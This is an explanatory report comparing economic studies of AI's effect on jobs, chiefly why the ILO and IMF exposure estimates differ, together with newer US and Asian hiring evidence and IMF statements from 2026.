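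The same problem affects the Yale Budget Lab's analysis of October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), the lab found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, and the mix of occupations had not clearly shifted in step with AI's arrival. This is good evidence against large economy-wide losses, and the Stanford team did not find such losses either. But it does not rule out a fall in hiring among a few million young workers, and AI's effect cannot be isolated from the lack of a correlation any better than from a positive one.

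In a European Central Bank (ECB) study, Pommer (2026) found a wider split between occupations. Pommer divided American occupations into three groups by the risk that AI would substitute for people. Between 2019 and 2025, employment in high-risk jobs, such as economist and graphic designer, fell by more than 4% on average, while employment in low-risk jobs, such as electrician and high school teacher, grew. With other factors held equal, high-risk jobs grew by about 15 percentage points less, according to Freedom 96.9's *AI boom's US employment, wage impact muted so far, ECB study finds*. Pay did not diverge in the same way. Pommer attributes the wider employment gap to AI, but the evidence for that cause is weaker than the evidence for the gap itself, because the period starts three years before ChatGPT and includes the pandemic, and a risk score does not record whether an employer used AI.

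The largest estimate comes from the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, and RAISE US. In November 2026 they estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected (Irwin and Brown 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). They extended the 2005–2019 growth trend to the present, which gave about 33.4 million jobs, and compared that with the actual 31.9 million. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers found that most of the missing workers had never been hired, which fits the Stanford results and Green's explanation of how firms adjust.

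The researchers' method cannot separate the effect of AI from that of other changes since 2019, and they name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. The estimated shortfall also depends heavily on the assumed trend in white-collar employment, and would disappear if the assumed growth after 2019 were about two-thirds of a percentage point a year lower. Their figures on job postings are more specific to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8% below its average since 2021, while the share across the broader economy had barely changed.

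## The ILO and the IMF: why one counts few jobs at risk and the other 40%

The American studies measure how employment has changed since generative AI arrived. Researchers at the ILO and the IMF estimated how many jobs AI could affect worldwide, and their best-known numbers look contradictory. The ILO's *Generative AI and jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond, 2023) classed occupations that account for 2.3% of global employment as open to automation. Five months later, Cazzaniga and colleagues estimated in an IMF note that almost 40% of global employment was exposed to AI.

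The ILO and IMF figures can both be right, because the ILO counts only occupations in which generative AI could do most of the tasks, while the IMF also counts jobs that AI is more likely to help than to replace.

### How the ILO sorts occupations

Gmyrek and colleagues started with the International Standard Classification of Occupations, which lists the typical tasks of each occupation. They had OpenAI's language model GPT-4 score each task from 0 to 1 by how far the technology could automate it. They then calculated each occupation's average score and standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread.

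Occupations with a high average and little spread went into the automation group, because AI could do most of what the worker does. Those with a low average and a wide spread went into the augmentation group, where AI does some of the tasks and the worker keeps the job. The researchers called the occupations in between "the big unknown". They then used ILO employment data to calculate each group's share of the world's jobs.

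The ILO's 2025 revision puts an occupation in the most exposed group if its tasks' average score is at least 0.6 and that average minus the standard deviation is at least 0.5. An occupation with four tasks scored 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6 qualifies, because its average is 0.7 and its standard deviation is about 0.07, a difference of about 0.63. A second occupation, with scores of 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, contains a more automatable task than any in the first, but its average is only 0.35, so it falls in the least exposed of the four groups that the ILO counts as exposed.

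The augmentation group, with 13% of world employment, was much larger than the automation group. Exposure scores were generally low except in clerical work, where GPT-4 rated 24% of tasks as highly exposed and another 58% as moderately exposed. High-income countries employ more clerks, so 5.5% of their jobs were open to automation, compared with 0.4% in low-income countries. Clerical work is also an important source of jobs for women. In high-income countries, the automation group included 7.8% of women's jobs and 2.9% of men's.

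The ILO researchers concluded that AI would change far more jobs than it eliminated. UN DESA's summary of the study, *AI is more likely to improve the quality of jobs*, lists work intensity and workers' autonomy as the things most likely to change. The title is more optimistic than that finding, because a clerk who keeps the job may like it less if software sets the pace of work.

### The ILO's 2025 revision

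The ILO's 2023 study used a language model to rate what language models could do. Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025) added human judgment in the revision, *Generative AI and Jobs*. They surveyed 1,640 people working in Poland, who gave 52,558 ratings of 2,861 tasks from their own broad fields of work. Experts reviewed and adjusted the scores, and the researchers used the results to build an AI system that scored the remaining tasks.

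They also replaced the three groups with four levels of exposure. About 24% of the world's jobs fall into one of the four levels, and 3.3% into the highest, which corresponds roughly to the old automation group. The highest level covers 4.7% of women's jobs and 2.4% of men's worldwide, compared with 9.6% and 3.5% in high-income countries. The share of jobs in any of the four levels is 34% in high-income countries and 11% in low-income ones.

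Average scores for clerical occupations fell. Tasks such as scheduling appointments and taking meeting notes had scored as high as 0.9 in 2023, but two years of use showed that people still had to do much of the work. Scores rose for web developers, database specialists and some financial occupations because AI systems could now handle images and video and carry out some tasks in several steps. Clerks still make up most of the highest level.

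It is unclear whether total exposure fell between the two studies. Gmyrek and colleagues report that 20.5% of employment is in the exposure levels below the highest, down from 29.2% in 2023 for augmentation and the "big unknown" combined. That comparison uses 16.2% for the big unknown, but the 2023 text gave 8.6%. If 8.6% is correct, total exposure was 23.9% in 2023 and has barely changed.

### How the IMF reaches 40%

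Cazzaniga and colleagues took their exposure scores from the Felten, Raj and Seamans index, which the OECD also used. They added a second score, developed by Pizzinelli and others, for complementarity, meaning how likely AI is to support an exposed job rather than replace it. This score depends on the social, ethical and physical setting of the work and the skills it requires.

The second score separates judges from clerks, who are both highly exposed because they work with text, which AI handles well. Society is unlikely to let an unsupervised AI decide court cases, so AI will probably make judges more productive. Clerks have less of this protection. Surgeons and lawyers are in the same group as judges, and telemarketers are in the same group as clerks.

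The team applied the two scores to employment data for 142 countries. The table gives the results as percentages of employment.

| Country group | Exposed | More likely to be helped | More at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 60 | 27 | 33 |
| Emerging market economies | 40 | 16 | 24 |
| Low-income countries | 26 | 8 | 18 |

Low-income countries have fewer exposed jobs than advanced economies, but a larger share of those jobs are at risk, about 69% compared with 55%. Managers and professionals, whose jobs tend to have high complementarity with AI, are scarcer in poorer countries.

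Like the OECD's 27%, the IMF's 40% depends on the cutoff the researchers chose. An occupation counts as highly exposed if it scores above the median, so the figure would stay the same if AI became twice as good at everything. The global figure is 40% rather than 50% because many of the world's workers farm or do manual work, which mostly scores below the median. Rich countries have more office workers, so their figure is 60%.

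### One job under both methods

Bank tellers belong to the clerical support group, which Cazzaniga and colleagues describe as generally high in exposure and low in complementarity. If a bank employs 100 tellers, the IMF method would normally count all 100 as both exposed and at risk.

Gmyrek and colleagues put tellers in the second-highest of their four levels. Occupations at that level have an average task score between 0.5 and 0.6, and some of their tasks are much less exposed than others. The same 100 tellers therefore count towards the ILO's 24% but not its 3.3%. Two organizations can agree that AI could do much of a teller's work and still report very different numbers of jobs at risk.

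The IMF's 40% is best compared with the ILO's 24%, since both include jobs that AI may only change. Part of the remaining difference arises because the IMF uses the median as a cut-off and its index covers older kinds of AI, such as image recognition, while the ILO scored only generative AI. The two teams also take different approaches; the ILO researchers treat an occupation as protected when AI cannot do enough of its tasks, while the IMF team treats it as protected when people are unlikely to let AI do those tasks unsupervised.

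The kind of protection the IMF team describes can disappear without any technical progress. For example, the team notes that patients may welcome a consultation with an AI in places where trained doctors are scarce.

The ILO researchers also use tellers as their example of how an exposed occupation can survive. When cash machines took over withdrawals in the 1990s, branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and hired more tellers, who did more advising and customer service. Gmyrek and colleagues expect many digital occupations to adapt similarly, though they leave open whether employers will retrain existing staff or replace them with younger specialists. They also accept that even partial automation could reduce how many workers an occupation needs. The teller case depended on banks wanting more branches, and such demand can run out, as it did for cotton cloth.

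### What the counts leave out

The ILO describes its figures as an upper limit, reached only if employers adopted the technology fully. It lists poor internet access, unreliable electricity, cost and a lack of digital skills among the obstacles. In the IMF working paper *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, Fan and Nguyen (2026) looked at actual use and found that AI had hardly spread beyond a small group of professionals in developing economies. They estimated that AI's current time savings were worth $2.7 trillion, or 3.4% of GDP.

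The ILO's upper limit applies only to AI as it stood at the start of 2025, and more capable systems could automate more tasks. The IMF team left out AI combined with robots. Both estimates leave out new jobs and any effect on pay, as does the White House team's count of threatened driving jobs.

Cazzaniga and colleagues used a separate economic model to study incomes. In its most favourable case, where AI strongly complements workers and greatly raises productivity, incomes increase for most people. Those results depend on assumptions the team chose, whereas the exposure figures come from employment data.

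### How far each accepts the historical analogy

The ILO researchers expect most occupations to change as the tellers' did, by losing some tasks and gaining others. They leave open whether total employment will rise or fall.

The IMF team sees a sharper difference from past automation in who is at risk. Earlier automation mainly threatened workers in the middle of the pay scale. But in the two advanced and four emerging economies the team studied in detail, the share of workers in jobs at risk from AI was similar at almost every income level. The jobs AI is likely to help were concentrated among the well paid, especially in India and, to a lesser extent, the United States. AI could therefore threaten some highly paid workers while raising the incomes of others. Owners of AI systems, or of shares in companies that profit from them, could also gain, which would widen the wealth gap even if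 employment recovered.

AI resembles past automation in some ways. Cazzaniga and colleagues mention that calculators reduced the number of accountants when accounting was a fairly skilled job. They also cite research showing that routine jobs in the United States declined mostly because fewer people without work moved into them, which suggests automation hurt job seekers more than people already in those jobs. The drop in hiring of young Americans in exposed occupations since 2022 may therefore resemble the effects of computers more closely than those of automating telephone exchanges.

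The note's evidence on whether displaced workers recover is mixed. College graduates in Brazil and the United Kingdom often moved from the kinds of jobs now at risk into the kinds AI is likely to help. Workers without higher education moved less easily, and older workers may struggle to find new jobs. These moves took place before generative AI, when the jobs people moved into were not also changing.

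### The IMF's hiring evidence from 2026

Newer IMF research looks at what employers are doing. *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future* (Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that about one in ten vacancies in advanced economies asked for at least one new skill, often in information technology or AI. According to the IMF's *New Skills and AI Are Reshaping the Future of Work* (2026), American regions where such vacancies spread faster also gained more jobs, though this may be because growing regions attract employers who want new skills. The same article found that in regions with high demand for AI skills, employment in AI-vulnerable occupations was 3.6% lower after five years than in regions with less demand. Those five years began before ChatGPT was released, so generative AI cannot account for the whole period.

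In October 2026 Divya Kirti, a senior economist in the IMF's Asia and Pacific Department, said that hiring demand had fallen by about 10% in jobs where AI is more useful. Kirti added that employers still wanted people in these jobs, but people who could use AI to do more (Liu, 2026, *AI reshapes global labor market, opens new paths to entrepreneurship*). The 10% figure comes from the IMF's regional outlook for Asia and the Pacific, which is separate from its World Economic Outlook.

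*IMF 아시아 AI 일자리 보고서* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on the regional study, describes how IMF economists collected about 40 million online job advertisements from 19 Asian economies, up to April 2026. They compared more and less exposed occupations within the same country, industry and month, and adjusted for how easily people could do each job from home. The two groups had moved almost together before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The more exposed occupations began to fall behind in 2024 and 2025.

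The 10% is the gap between advertisements for exposed jobs and those for other jobs. If postings for exposed jobs fell from 100 to 95 while postings for other jobs rose from 100 to 105, the gap would be about 10%, even though exposed postings had fallen by only 5%. The timing also rules out other causes less firmly than it seems to, because interest rates were high and growth was slowing in the same years. Online advertisements miss much informal and small-business hiring, which is a serious limitation in poorer countries.

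According to Lee, the gap appeared when AI could complete tasks that take a person about an hour, and it did not widen when AI could do a day's work. That is fairly good evidence that job losses do not rise in step with what AI can do. Firms that asked for AI skills were hiring faster than others, even in exposed occupations, but they made up only about 6% of firms.

A drop in hiring can reduce employment for years, even if the drop stops getting bigger. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers, 20% of whom leave each year, and employers used to hire 20 replacements a year. If they now hire 18 a year, employment falls to 98 after one year and about 96 after two, and it keeps falling towards 90. Lee reports that the IMF also expects the effects to build up slowly. Only about 5% of workers in the study changed occupation in a year, and the economists saw no shift towards less exposed work.

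The Asian study also weakens one reassuring result of the 2024 note, that poorer countries face less immediate disruption. Countries such as India, Indonesia and the Philippines need to create many jobs for young people, and the IMF economists found that these new jobs are more exposed to AI than the ones the countries have now. A count based on today's farmers and labourers does not include them.

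### The 40% in October 2026

Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, called AI's effect on jobs a "slow-moving tsunami" at the Fund's annual meetings that month. *IMF chief warns AI's 'slow-moving tsunami' is coming* (Fore, 2026) reports that she was most worried about young people, because the routine jobs they used to start in are disappearing. The ILO also warned about youth employment in 2026. In Singapore, whose president shared the stage with Georgieva, 74.4% of university graduates found full-time work in 2025, down from 79.4% a year earlier.

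Yet Georgieva also called it a myth that AI is shrinking demand for people. She said it is "shifting demand for people now", but that this might change. The two statements are consistent if new jobs are appearing outside the fields young people trained for. She pointed to growth in lower-paid work such as restaurant jobs, which would keep total employment up while leaving many graduates worse off.

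The 40% appeared again at the same meetings, and Fore attributes it to the October 2026 World Economic Outlook. It seems to be the 2024 figure rather than a new estimate, because the IMF had already used "nearly 40 percent" in January and the economists who studied Asia still relied on the exposure index published in 2023. The 2024 note called these jobs exposed, but Fore makes the stronger claim that they "will be augmented, downgraded, or eliminated". Liu reports only that they could be affected, which is closer to what a ranking of occupations can support.

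The Irish Times' *'A slow-moving tsunami'* (2026) reports that Georgieva also worries AI could shift income from labour to capital, a risk the 2024 note had also raised. She warned that major disruption to jobs would reduce spending and tax revenue, leaving governments with less money just as more workers needed help. Lee writes that in one scenario in the Asian outlook, the next recession brings out AI's effects on jobs all at once. For a more disruptive scenario, the IMF raises the question of taxing the gains from AI.
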